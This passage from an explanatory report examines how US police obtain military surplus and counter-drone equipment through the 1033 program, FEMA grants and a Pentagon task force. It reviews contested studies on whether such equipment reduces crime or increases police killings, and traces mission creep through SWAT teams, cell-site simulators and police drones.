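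The SAFER SKIES Act added a second source of money by opening two existing Justice Department programs to counter-drone purchases: the Justice Assistance Grants, which the department distributes largely by population and violent crime, and the Community Oriented Policing Services grants, best known for helping to hire officers. Both programs also fund other police needs, so a police chief must weigh a jammer against radios, overtime or new recruits. That competition may restrain purchases more than a dedicated counter-drone fund does.

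The Pentagon contributes mainly through Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which it set up in August 2025 to test and deliver counter-drone equipment. The task force serves military bases first but also helps police. Scher (2025), an officer of the task force, writes in *Joint Interagency Task Force Integrates Skills, Creates Layered Counter-Drone Defense* that the Defense Logistics Agency, which also gives away surplus rifles, was helping police turn their FEMA grants into contracts for new counter-drone systems. Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, reported that the task force had committed another $100 million for mobile equipment to protect World Cup stadiums and fan zones.

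The task force also runs an online marketplace for counter-drone equipment. Scher described it as a place where police and federal agencies could see military test data and buy proven systems. But when it opened, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced access for its own users and other federal agencies. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF Brings Counter-UAS Marketplace to Initial Operational Capability*, buyers need a government-issued smart card, and the catalogue amounts to an approved list for military bases. Few local departments would have such cards, though they could still benefit if officials shared the test data. However, the military tests equipment chiefly for its own needs, and a system that performs well over a desert base may be a poor choice over a crowd.

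Police acquire skills separately from equipment. The FBI decides which officers attend its counter-drone school, where places are scarce. California required grant applicants to prove that they had registered with the school, according to Cal OES's *FY 2025 C-UAS Grant Program Application Webinar* (2025), but registration does not guarantee a place. Under the 1033 program, by contrast, each department trains its own officers and certifies that it has done so. The FBI's control makes the standard of training more uniform, but officers have to wait for places. Departments also lose skills, but not equipment, when trained officers leave.

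### Surplus and new equipment compared

The table sets out the equipment channels. It omits the task force's World Cup equipment, which was a single commitment.

| Channel | Who decides | Who pays | Who owns it | Main condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1033, controlled | State coordinator, then Defense Logistics Agency | Police pay shipping and upkeep | Pentagon, except some small arms since 2026 | Local authorization, published rules, yearly training | State and federal inspectors |
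| 1033, uncontrolled | State coordinator, then Defense Logistics Agency | Police pay shipping and upkeep | Police | Police work only, at first | State, under its own property laws |
| 1122 | State official | Police | Police | Drug, security or emergency work | State official, before the order |
| Loan | Pentagon | Police, unless the Pentagon waives the charge | Pentagon | No harm to military readiness | Pentagon |
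| FEMA counter-drone grant | FEMA, then the state | Federal government, until 2028 | Police | Link to terrorism | State and FEMA |
| Justice Department grants | Justice Department, state or city | Mostly federal government | Police | Purposes of the grant | Justice Department |

The armed forces decide, for their own reasons, what becomes surplus. When wars end or a new model arrives, trucks and rifles become available, and police see what they can use. Supply seems to largely determine what police get, since program officials told GAO that most denied requests failed because another agency had already claimed the item. Counter-drone purchases, by contrast, start with a threat, at least on paper. A state has to explain what it wants to protect and how, and in the first round FEMA awarded extra money partly according to the security rating of the events a state was hosting.

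The cost to the public also differs. The government has already paid for surplus equipment, but giving it to police can still lead to new spending. GAO's *Excess Personal Property* found a risk that federal civilian agencies were buying new equipment of kinds that police had taken from the surplus first. Counter-drone equipment is bought at full price. FEMA's $250 million in counter-drone funding for a single year exceeds the $164 million of surplus that the 1033 program transferred in fiscal 2025, even though the surplus is valued at its original price.

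Police have to maintain both military vehicles and counter-drone equipment, but the two age differently. An old truck needs tyres and parts, which a county garage can supply. A radio sensor needs a current library of drone signals, and even if well maintained, it becomes less useful as more drones fly without radio links. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that military counter-drone systems may need replacing every four or five years, so a city that bought one in 2026 could face a second purchase around 2030, after the grant has ended. Nobody is obliged to take back an outdated jammer, whereas a department can return an unwanted armoured vehicle if it pays for transport.

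Police departments are tempted to request too much surplus equipment, because a request costs almost nothing, and then to find routine work for it to satisfy a rule requiring its use. Counter-drone grants have no such rule but create other pressures. Officials who describe a serious threat have a better chance of a large award, and departments that want more money after 2028 will need to show results from the first grant. Legal limits make it hard to use a jammer merely to prove its value. Sensors face fewer obstacles and can run every day, so they are more likely to be used routinely.

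Military surplus could eventually become a channel for counter-drone equipment too. The armed forces are buying jammers and radars now and will replace them as drones change. The 1033 statute's short list of banned items includes neither, although the Defense Logistics Agency's longer list or the rules on radio transmitters might still prevent transfers of jammers. If they did not, a small department could obtain a jammer that the military had judged out of date for the price of shipping, without showing that it faced any threat from drones.

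## Did surplus military equipment cut crime or make policing more violent?

In 2017, economists published the first two statistical studies of the 1033 program's effects in the same issue of an American Economic Association journal. Both concluded that surplus equipment had some benefits and did not make officers deadlier. Within about three years, other researchers showed that the records both papers used could not support those conclusions. Researchers disagree about whether the equipment leads police to kill more people.

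Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, matched, by county, federal records of more than 176,000 transfers of equipment to about 8,000 police agencies with FBI crime figures for 2006 to 2012. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in the value of a county's equipment cut crime the following year by 5.9 offences per 100,000 people, or 0.24 percent of the average county's rate of about 2,470. Robbery, assault, burglary, larceny and car theft fell, while homicide did not measurably change. Because arrests did not rise, they concluded that the equipment deterred offenders rather than helping police catch them. They found no effect on assaults on officers or on the number of people police killed.

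The effect on crime was small, but the equipment was also inexpensive, averaging $58,000 a year per county. Bove and Gavrilova valued the crimes prevented by an extra $5,800 of equipment at roughly $112,000.

The companion paper, *Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017), studied tactical weapons, optics and vehicles, using hand-collected data on complaints against police. It found that this equipment reduced assaults on officers and complaints against them, increased drug arrests and did not increase deaths among suspects.

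The papers influenced policy almost at once. In August 2017 President Trump rescinded President Obama's 2015 limits on the program. Attorney General Jeff Sessions told a police conference that "studies have shown this equipment reduces crime rates", and that it also reduced complaints and assaults on officers. He summarised the papers accurately, according to a Good Authority article (2020) by Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and Ayse Eldes, then an undergraduate there. In the same week, the University of Tennessee publicised *Peacekeeping Force* with a release in which Mccoy (2017) wrote that the program "does not cause police to be more aggressive".

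### Why a simple comparison misleads

Researchers cannot just compare departments that have armoured vehicles with departments that do not, because police choose whether to ask for them. Take three towns, with invented numbers, where 100 violent crimes a year is normal:

- In Ashby, police hear that a gang is moving in and ask for an armoured vehicle. Crime would have risen to 130. The vehicle deters some offenders, so it rises to 120.
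- In Barton, police ask for a vehicle after an unusually bad year with 130 crimes. Crime would have fallen back to 100 anyway, and it does. The vehicle makes no difference.
- In Corley, police ask for nothing and crime stays at 100.

| Town | Crimes before | Crimes after | Crimes after if no vehicle had come | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 100 | 120 | 130 | 20 more | 10 fewer |
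| Barton | 130 | 100 | 100 | 30 fewer | None |
| Corley (no vehicle) | 100 | 100 | 100 | None | None |

Comparing crime before and after a police department receives a military vehicle can make a useful vehicle look harmful or a useless one look effective, because the comparison doesn't show how much crime there would have been without the vehicle. The same problem affects studies of police shootings. A department that expects armed confrontations may ask for rifles, and its officers may then shoot more people whether or not the rifles arrive.

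Economists try to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much equipment a department receives but has no other connection with crime there. They use it to predict how much equipment each department would get, then test whether crime changes with the predicted amount. Ashby's fear of a gang cannot distort the result because the prediction doesn't use it.

Bove and Gavrilova used American military spending as their instrument. When the Pentagon spends heavily, as it did during the war in Afghanistan, it later has more surplus to give away, and a county's crime rate doesn't affect the military budget. Because spending in a given year is the same for every county, they multiplied it by the share of years in which each county had received any equipment. They then tested whether crime fell further in frequent recipients than in infrequent ones after years of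 high spending. An ordinary comparison without the instrument had shown no relationship between equipment and crime, so their finding depends on the instrument being valid.

The method is sound only if nothing else that moved with military spending affected crime differently in frequent and infrequent recipients. Spending rose and then fell over the seven years, and other influences on crime could have followed a similar curve. The study controlled for unemployment, poverty and income. It also allowed each county its own crime trend, and the estimated effect grew when it did. But those trends were straight lines, which cannot account for an influence that rises and then falls.

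The largest reduction in crime came from nonmilitary items such as office supplies, furniture and plumbing parts. A 10 percent increase in these cut crime by almost seven offences per 100,000 people. Bove and Gavrilova suggest that better-equipped offices may free officers for patrols. That is possible, but it fits badly with their main explanation, that visible military equipment frightens offenders. The result could also mean that the instrument reflected something other than equipment. For weapons, the instrument predicted deliveries too poorly to support a conclusion, yet the government cited the paper when it restored access to military weapons.

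Harris and colleagues relied on what surplus was available and what it cost police to obtain. Police collect the equipment from particular warehouses and pay for transport, so nearby departments pay less than distant ones. Distance from a warehouse has no obvious link to crime, but the warehouses are on military bases, and towns near bases may differ from other towns.

### The trouble with the 2014 list

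Both papers took their equipment figures from a list that the Pentagon released in 2014 after a freedom of information request. In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2020) could reproduce the published results from that list, but not from better records. Anna Gunderson said the team spent a year trying to diagnose the problem, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020).

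Part of the problem was that the list did not show when departments returned, destroyed or passed on their equipment. Emory University describes it as a record of what the government had shipped and where, while Eldes and Lowande describe it as a record of what agencies held in 2014, without reliable dates of receipt. The 2017 papers nevertheless used it to construct a year-by-year account of what police had. Eldes and Lowande later tracked inventories over five years and found that about one in five weapons and vehicles were returned or moved elsewhere.

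An instrumental variable may not fix this, because it corrects for random errors and these probably were not random. If the list showed what police held in 2014, equipment delivered in 2006 had eight years to disappear from it, while equipment delivered in 2012 had only two. Departments may also have returned equipment because crime had changed.

The county totals caused a separate error. The 2014 release did not identify which department had which items. If crime falls in a city while police in a suburb of the same county acquire an armoured vehicle, the county's figures show more equipment and less crime, so the vehicle appears to have reduced crime in a city where it was never used. Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to assume that a relationship between group totals also holds for the group's members.

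The Obama administration had required quarterly inventories and routine audits, which produced better records. Gunderson and colleagues used these records to follow individual departments over time and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. The records still had flaws. According to Criminal Legal News' *Study*, the team compared inventories from 2014 and 2018 and found that items had appeared in some departments during a period when police could not lawfully acquire them.

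The newer records remove the reason to believe that equipment had an effect between 2006 and 2012, but they cover later years, so they do not prove that it had none. Nobody is likely to settle the question, because the federal government did not keep inventories from before 2014 and many departments kept few records of their own. The problem also extends beyond two papers. Eldes and Lowande counted 14 studies of the program's effects written between 2015 and 2019, seven of which directly cited the lists that newspapers and broadcasters had obtained.

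### The 2015 recall

Lowande studied what happened when police had to give up equipment, which avoided the question of why they had acquired it. Under Obama's 2015 order, the government banned tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets, grenade launchers and weapons of .50 calibre or more, and recalled those that police already held. Police could keep wheeled armoured vehicles and ordinary rifles under tighter conditions. The recall was a natural experiment, meaning that an outside decision, rather than the departments' own choices, changed what equipment they held.

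*Police demilitarization and violent crime* (Lowande, 2020) found that recalling military equipment from police departments had negligible or undetectable effects on violent crime and officer safety. The study used 3.8 million archived inventory records to compare several hundred departments that had lost equipment with departments that had kept similar equipment. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, so a nationwide rise or fall in crime cancels out.

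The records also showed that earlier information was incomplete. In a typical three-month period, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from departments' inventories and more than 4,000 arrived by transfer, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

An undetectable effect may still be real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 departments lost equipment, 300 kept theirs, and each had 80 violent crimes a year. Each group would have 24,000 crimes a year, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 155, or 0.65 percent. The method compares four such totals, before and after for each group, which raises the typical error to about 1.3 percent. Researchers usually want an effect twice that size before they trust it, so a change of 1 or 2 percent would go unnoticed. Real crime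 varies by more than chance, so the threshold would be higher still.

Bove and Gavrilova's 2017 estimate implies that doubling a county's equipment would cut crime by about 1.7 percent. A recall study of this size could rule out the surge in violence that opponents of the recall had warned of, but not an effect as small as 1.7 percent. It would be even less able to detect changes in officer safety, because assaults on officers are less common than violent crime as a whole.

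Lowande's result also applies mainly to the equipment the government took back. According to the ACLU's *Trump Just Gave Thousands of Bayonets And Hundreds of Grenade Launchers Back*, the ban covered thousands of bayonets and hundreds of grenade launchers. Police seldom need either, so losing them was unlikely to change the crime rate. The result is good evidence that a government can recall such items safely, but weaker evidence about recalling armoured vehicles that a SWAT team uses every month.

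### Does the equipment lead police to kill more people?

The United States has no complete official count of people killed by its police. Police report deaths voluntarily, and official sources have captured about half of them at best. Most researchers use Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers and journalists compile from news reports and public records. *Using Crowd-Sourced Data to Explore Police-Related-Deaths in the United States (2000–2017)* (Finch et al., 2019) compared the database with the records of 328 agencies in 11 states and found nothing missing in nine of the states. It judged that this may be the best available way to collect all police-related deaths. The database also includes suicides and accidents during encounters with police, so researchers have to decide which deaths to count.

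In *Militarization and police violence*, Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues (2017) built on Kraska's four dimensions to argue that military equipment brings military training, language and tactics, and that officers eventually turn to force sooner as a result. They tested this in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, the only states with complete Fatal Encounters data when they began. Their main analysis used 390 observations, each covering one county in one year, and controlled for population, income, violent crime, drug use and the size of the Black population.

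The expected number of police killings in the next year was 0.287 in a county that had received no equipment and 0.656 in a county that had received the maximum. Campaigners often quote this 129 percent increase, but it compares the two extremes. The same estimate implies that doubling a county's equipment would raise expected killings by only about 4 percent.

Police might ask for equipment because they expect violence, so Delehanty and colleagues repeated the analysis with dogs that police had killed, reasoning that departments do not consider pets when they request equipment. Expected dog deaths rose from 0.009 to 0.161 between the same extremes, although the result was only weakly significant. The test is not decisive, because a department that plans more drug raids may both ask for more equipment and encounter more dogs.

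The sample covers only four mostly small states, so one populous county, such as the one containing Las Vegas, could strongly affect the results. Lawson (2019) analyzed more than 11,000 observations of individual agencies and also found that killings by police rose with the amount of equipment.

*Police safety, killings by the police* (Masera, 2021) has the most ambitious design. It improves on the idea that police near a storage site get equipment more cheaply. Masera compared departments within 20 kilometres of a military base that had a 1033 storage site with departments equally close to a base that had none. Both groups were exposed to the effects of a nearby base, but the first had easier access to the large amount of equipment that came home from Iraq and Afghanistan after 2009. The two groups had similar levels and trends before then. Afterwards, departments near a storage site gained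 $1.76 more equipment per resident.

For every extra dollar of military equipment per resident, police shot and killed 0.76 more people per million each year, when the national rate was 2.7 per million. Masera calculates that the equipment caused 64 additional killings a year, though the standard error implies a range of about 8 to 120. Deaths that the equipment should not affect, such as suicides and accidents, did not change, which supports the study's design.

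Masera also found that police militarization caused 12,440 more assaults on officers a year, whereas Harris and colleagues had reported fewer. A companion study by Masera found less violent crime where police had received more equipment, although some of that crime had moved to neighbouring areas. On Masera's account, the equipment reduces some crime but leads to more deaths and more assaults on officers.

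These are striking effects for equipment worth a few dollars per resident, but the equipment figures are the weak point. Masera estimated each department's holdings by adding up recorded deliveries, without accounting for returns and transfers. The University of Michigan said the data problems Lowande found also affect studies that conclude equipment makes police more violent.

In *Fatal outcomes of militarization* (2021), Koslicki and colleagues examined how much such choices can change the answer. They analysed municipal police departments using the raw data, then again after cleaning both the equipment records and the Fatal Encounters data. In the raw data, departments with more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. In the cleaned data, that relationship vanished, but departments with more items of equipment killed modestly more people. This second relationship also disappeared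 when the researchers separated departments by size.

Department size could explain much of the link between military equipment and police killings. Large departments acquire more items, and their officers meet more armed suspects. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the 7 percent of Georgia's agencies with surplus military equipment accounted for 17 percent of the 261 people whom police shot dead over ten years. If those agencies were larger than average, some of that gap would exist even without the equipment. But splitting a sample by size to account for this leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

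Koslicki and colleagues also questioned the 2017 papers' finding that equipment had no effect on suspect deaths. Bove and Gavrilova say they took their figures for those deaths from an FBI dataset on officers killed and assaulted, but Koslicki and colleagues say that dataset does not record suspect deaths. Harris and colleagues say they got their figures from Bove and Gavrilova. Until someone establishes where the numbers came from, neither 2017 paper is useful evidence on killings.

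Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how rare police killings are in any one place. Masera counted 1,197 in 2013 across more than 16,000 local agencies, or about one for every thirteen. Most agencies record none in most years, so a few deaths or the choice of statistical model can change a result. The relationship Lawson found was not statistically significant in a version of the analysis that specifically accounted for the many zeros.

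Studies also differ on which departments acquire equipment. Koslicki and colleagues cite a study that found agencies in areas with high violent crime and large Black populations were more likely to get any. Masera found that the value of equipment per resident was highest in rural counties with high unemployment in Republican states. These findings can both be true, since the first is about whether a department takes part and the second is about how much it receives for its size. But a study that corrects for one pattern may not correct for the other.

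Masera's study provides the strongest evidence that the equipment increases killings, because its design directly addresses the problem that departments ask for equipment when they expect trouble. It would be more persuasive if the result held with complete inventories. Campaigners have overstated the research, much as Sessions did from the other side. Cole (2021), a Portland resident, told Oregon's legislature that all the available data showed that militarization harms public safety.

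Some newer work focuses on the records. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization* presents an open database in response to a 2023 article by Koslicki. It says that little is known about how much equipment an agency has, how officers use it or what effects it has.

### What carries over to counter-drone equipment

These estimates cannot be applied directly to jammers because they measure how rifles, vehicles and sometimes office furniture affected street crime and police shootings. Masera suggests that military equipment leads to killings by making officers' mistakes deadlier, drawing them into more dangerous operations and encouraging aggression. The first mechanism does not apply to jammers, which cannot shoot anyone, and the other two apply only if counter-drone teams start to operate like raid squads.

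Radio sensors lead officers to people they would not otherwise have met, which raises the question of whether those encounters turn violent. *The Risks of Operational Militarization* (Carriere and Encinosa, 2017) found that assaults on officers fell as police acquired more armour and clothing, but rose as they acquired more surveillance equipment and robots. This correlation across states, drawn from the Pentagon's records of the program, gives police a reason to record what happens when they approach a drone's operator, but not a reason to expect violence.

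The problem of Ashby and Barton does apply to counter-drone equipment. FEMA's first counter-drone grants went to the places where officials expected the most trouble, so anyone who later compares those places with the rest of the country will probably find more drone incidents where there is more equipment.

Counter-drone sensors affect the data used to evaluate them. A new sensor detects drones that nobody would have noticed, so a city that buys one may record more incursions even while fewer drones arrive. The 1033 studies did not face this problem, because an armoured vehicle does not change how many burglaries victims report. Officials seeking another grant could present the increase in recorded incursions as a growing threat, and a critic could present it as proof that the equipment had failed.

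Hostile drone attacks are far rarer than police killings, which are too rare to give stable results in small samples, so comparing cities is unlikely to show whether jammers prevent attacks. Police can instead measure things that happen often or that they can stage, such as how many test drones the sensors miss, how often birds set off alarms, how long officers take to decide and how often jamming disrupts other radios.

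The July 2026 rule should produce better evidence on equipment use than the 1033 program did, because agencies must report each mitigation. Those reports will not cover equipment that sits unused or passes to another department. Federal grant rules require an equipment count only once every two years, whereas Lowande could use quarterly inventories. A recall like the one in 2015 would also be harder to carry out, since police own the counter-drone equipment they buy with grants.

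The FBI's counter-drone school has too few places, which makes a better experiment possible. If the bureau chose by lottery among qualified departments whenever applications exceeded places, researchers could fairly compare how trained departments and those still waiting handled drones. They would not need an instrumental variable to account for why some departments had acquired the capability and others had not.

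## How does equipment meant for rare emergencies come into routine use?

Most studies of the 1033 program measure what equipment police held. What it does to policing depends on how often officers use it and for what. Tools that police acquire for emergencies often spread to ordinary work, and this mission creep has several causes, which can operate separately:

- **Idle capacity.** A team that trains all year for a handful of emergencies has time to spare. The department has already paid for the equipment and training, so one more deployment costs little.
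- **Upkeep.** A police chief who must defend a yearly maintenance bill before the city council can do so more easily with a long list of deployments than with a vehicle that never left the garage.
- **Grants tied to activity.** Some funding rewards particular kinds of case, or requires police to use what they receive, as the one-year rule in some 1033 agreements does.
- **Prestige.** Officers compete to join elite units, and members want to do the work that sets them apart.
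- **Loose definitions.** A rule that reserves a team for "high-risk" work leaves commanders to decide what counts as high risk.
- **Secrecy.** Judges, councillors and residents cannot object to a use they have never heard of.

A tool may also spread because it does an ordinary job well. Wider use may then benefit the public, so it is not in itself evidence of abuse.

### SWAT teams

Most large American police departments formed their SWAT teams in the 1970s. *Militarizing American Police* (Kraska and Kappeler, 1997) surveyed agencies that served at least 50,000 people and had at least 100 officers. Of the 548 that replied, about 59 percent had a SWAT team or similar unit in 1982 and 89 percent had one in 1995. *Militarizing Mayberry and Beyond* (Kraska and Cubellis, 1997) found the same growth in smaller places.

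The teams also became busier. In the early 1980s the average team went out about 13 times a year. In 1995 the departments reported 25,201 call-outs, or roughly 51 per team. Three-quarters of these were to serve warrants, mostly in drug raids. Hostage-takings, barricades, terrorism and civil disturbances made up about 18 percent, or some nine call-outs per team. So the emergencies that justified the teams had probably not become more common, and nearly all the growth came from other work. The early figures are rougher because departments had to reconstruct them in 1996.

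Interviews with commanders help explain the growth. Police don't control when hostage-takings happen, but they can generate drug warrants by looking for drugs, and some teams served between 200 and 700 warrants a year. Cash that officers confiscated in raids sometimes paid for more equipment for the teams. Prestige also contributed. One commander who disapproved of patrolling in full tactical gear said his officers kept asking to wear their black uniforms on patrol because "they just want to be distinguishable". More than a fifth of departments used their teams to patrol high-crime areas.

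Some departments avoided or reversed mission creep. About one team in ten had kept to its original purpose. Seven departments had cut back sharply after officers killed or wounded innocent people or accidentally shot colleagues.

The ACLU's *War Comes Home* (2014) found a similar pattern in 818 SWAT deployments by 20 agencies, mostly in 2011 and 2012. In 79 percent of them the team was searching a home, and in 62 percent it was looking for drugs. Only 7 percent involved a hostage-taking, a barricade or an active shooter. When officers expected a weapon, they found one 35 percent of the time. That figure may be too low, because the ACLU recorded a probable "no" when a police report did not address a point. The sample is also not nationally representative. The ACLU asked more than 255 agencies for records, and 114 refused in whole or in part.

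The ACLU also found that police could obtain equipment by describing an unlikely emergency. Police in Keene, New Hampshire, cited the city's annual pumpkin festival as a possible terrorist target when they applied for a homeland security grant to buy an armoured vehicle. A city councillor said the danger of terrorism was "just something you put in the grant application to get the money".

Maryland has the most complete records of SWAT deployments because a state law, since expired, required every agency to log them all. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, obtained about 8,200 of these records, covering fiscal years 2010 to 2014. About 91 percent of the deployments were to serve search warrants, and fewer than 5 percent involved a barricaded person. Teams forced entry in 68 percent of deployments and fired shots in 1.2 percent. Someone died in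 about one in 900.

Police argue that a trained, armoured team is the safest way to search a house where someone may be armed. The low rate of shooting is consistent with that, though it does not show how ordinary officers would have fared in the same searches.

Maryland's SWAT teams went more often to Black neighbourhoods. Mummolo examined postcode areas policed by three large agencies, controlling for crime, unemployment, education and income. A 10 percent rise in the Black share of residents, say from 20 to 22 percent, was associated with about 10.9 percent more deployments per head, according to a 2021 correction. At county level, the relationship was not statistically significant with similar controls. A correlation from one state cannot explain the pattern, but it shows that Black neighbourhoods are more exposed when a team's work expands.

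Mummolo tested whether SWAT teams make people safer by comparing each of about 9,000 agencies across the country with itself in 2000, 2004 and 2008, as it gained or lost a team. Gaining a team did not reduce violent crime or attacks on officers. The first estimate was a 6.5 percent increase in violent crime, but this fell to a statistically insignificant 4.3 percent when the model allowed each agency its own trend. Within Maryland, additional SWAT deployments made no detectable difference, although an analysis that gave larger agencies more weight showed small declines in assaults on officers.

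Departments choose when to form a team, so these results have the same problem as the 1033 studies. The tests also miss some of what a team does in a real emergency, because a successful hostage rescue saves lives without changing the annual crime rate. The results are a better argument against routine use than against having a team, and Mummolo accepts that SWAT teams arguably remain necessary for violent emergencies.

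Routine use may also reduce public support for police. In two survey experiments, Mummolo showed people a mock news story about a police chief who wanted a larger budget, and varied only the photograph. It showed officers in ordinary uniform, officers with body armour and rifles, or such officers with an armoured vehicle. In the larger survey, of 4,465 people, the picture with the vehicle reduced people's desire for more patrols in their neighbourhood by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and support for police funding by about two points. Black and white respondents reacted similarly.

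An earlier, smaller online survey produced larger effects, but its results for the pictures without a vehicle did not recur in the second survey. Confidence in American police as a whole did not clearly change. The effects are small and come from a single photograph, and the experiments did not test whether they last.

### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and transmit their identifying numbers, and officers can find a particular phone by measuring its signal from several places. The device also picks up the phones of everyone else in range. The best-known model, the StingRay, came from Harris Corporation, a supplier to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The FBI was using cell-site simulators by the mid-1990s. Local police began to buy their own in the following decade, and some forces used homeland security grants to do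 so.

Police have a strong case for using simulators in serious crimes, because the devices can lead officers quickly to a kidnapper or a fugitive who is carrying a phone. But they find stolen phones just as well, and each extra use costs little. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007.

Secrecy allowed police use of cell-site simulators to grow with little challenge. The FBI required local police to sign non-disclosure agreements that barred them from describing the equipment, even in court. The agreements also let the FBI ask that prosecutors drop a case rather than reveal how officers had found the suspect. Police often asked judges for an order meant for a simpler device, which records the numbers a phone dials, and did not mention the simulator.

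Defence lawyers and journalists gradually uncovered the practice. In September 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its agents to get a warrant, except in emergencies and other exceptional cases, and to delete data about bystanders promptly. The policy also covered local police when they worked with federal agents, but not when they used their own devices alone.

Courts then began to restrict the use of cell-site simulators. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), which concerned a Baltimore man wanted for attempted murder, a Maryland appeals court held that police normally need a warrant to use one. It also criticised the non-disclosure agreement for keeping judges from the information they needed. The same year, a federal court in New York threw out evidence from a warrantless simulator search in *United States v. Lambis*. The District of Columbia's highest court ruled against warrantless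 use in *Jones v. United States* (2017). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone companies' records of a person's past movements, but did not decide whether police need one for real-time tracking.

None of these rulings confined simulators to terrorism or kidnapping. Police may use one to investigate an ordinary crime if they have a warrant, a requirement the courts imposed years after such use had become routine.

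### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police first used drones for searches, crash scenes and armed stand-offs. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, started sending them to ordinary emergency calls, a practice called "drone as first responder". An officer listens to incoming calls and launches a drone from a rooftop, often before a patrol car sets off. According to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5 percent of the department's calls. Disturbances involving a person made up nearly 12 percent of the drone calls, mental health evaluations 6 percent and domestic violence 5 percent.

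Chula Vista's example is spreading. About 1,500 police and sheriff's departments had drones of some kind by late 2024, up 150 percent since 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). A department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the agency granted 976 waivers for programs like Chula Vista's in the seven years to April 2025, when it simplified the process. It granted more than 1,000 in the next ten months. Some recipients are fire services and some have not started a program, so the waivers measure interest better than use.

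This growth is due in large part to how useful drones are. Chula Vista's drones reach urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes, against nearly 8 for a patrol car. One drone showed that a man thought to be waving a gun outside a restaurant was holding a cigarette lighter, so officers could approach him knowing that. In Pearland, Texas, drones alone resolve about a quarter of emergency calls, according to a former officer who started the program and is quoted in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. A Chula Vista captain told the University of Virginia that officers first resisted the drones and now expect them.

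The objections are about what else the cameras film and whether outsiders can check. WIRED analysed about 10,000 flights by Chula Vista's police drones and found that roughly one in ten had no link to a specific call, and that poorer residents were filmed more, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Police attributed the difference to the number of emergency calls from each neighbourhood, and WIRED largely confirmed this, Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* reports. Support for the program was strongest among lower-income residents. Chula Vista publishes its drones' flight paths but refused a journalist's request for a month of video, The Marshall Project (2023) reported, so outsiders could not check what the drones recorded.

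Running costs give Chula Vista's police department a reason to keep flying its drones. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* puts staff and maintenance at $1.5 million a year, about three times the purchase price of the whole fleet. Suppliers can also add functions after a city has approved a purchase. EFF reports that Flock Safety turned its drones into flying number-plate readers with very little extra software.

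Police departments that own drones do not always use them routinely. Police in San Diego, a large city, flew only 110 drone operations in the year to June 2025, mostly for SWAT support, high-risk operations or searches for suspects, according to inewsource (2026). In nearby Oceanside, police used a grant to buy a $235,000 drone for monitoring large events but rarely flew it, and the chief now wishes they had never bought it. Emergency equipment may go unused if it does no everyday job well.

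### From cameras to weapons

Guariglia (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for EFF, that police could soon go further and arm their drones. The article cites a June 2026 interview with Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which supplies many American police drones. Bry said the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its products. The article also cites a plan by the company Campus Guardian Angel to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida from autumn 2026. The drones would distract a gunman, crash into him or spray him with an irritant.

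Bry was talking about the armed forces, and Guariglia names no police department that has armed a drone. The taser maker Axon paused its plan for a taser-carrying drone after a public backlash. The prediction that armed police drones are near therefore depends mainly on the lack of laws against them, which leaves the decision largely to manufacturers and their customers. The worry is still reasonable, because in 2016 the Dallas police used a robot they owned for bomb disposal to deliver explosives that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

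Supporters of school drones argue that a drone already in the building might reach a gunman before any officer could. Guariglia answers that nobody has shown the drones would work against a real attacker, who might shoot at one and hit the children behind it. Another objection is mission creep. Most schools will never have a shooting, so the drones and their operators would be idle nearly all the time, as SWAT teams were before police began using them for drug raids, and it would be tempting to use the drones for something like a fight in a corridor.

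In 2022, San Francisco barred its police from using robots for deadly force. EFF wants broader laws that cover drones as well as ground robots, prohibit lesser harm such as pepper spray and tasers, and stop cities from buying armed machines. A purchase ban deals with idle equipment more directly than a rule on use, because officers cannot find new uses for equipment they don't have. But it would also leave them without an armed machine in a rare case like Dallas, when they might have a strong argument for using one.

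### Which causes apply to counter-drone equipment?

A jammer has fewer uses than a rifle. Officers can carry a rifle on patrol, to a protest or into a drug raid, but a jammer only blocks radio signals, and the disruption may be obvious to everyone nearby. A sensor network has many uses, because information about who is flying, where and when can help with almost any investigation. The table applies the six causes to jammers and sensor networks.

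| Cause | Jammers and takeover equipment | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Officers wait between events, with little else to jam | Can run every day at little extra cost |
| Upkeep | A yearly cost with few uses to justify it | A yearly cost with daily detections to justify it |
| Grants tied to activity | No rule requires use, but a future application needs results | A rising count of detections helps the next application |
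| Prestige | Scarce FBI training makes operators a small elite | Little, since most of the work is watching a screen |
| Loose definitions | Officers must first judge a drone a credible threat | Record harmless drones along with dangerous ones |
| Secrecy | Police must report each use to the federal government | Passive sensors give residents no sign that they are on |

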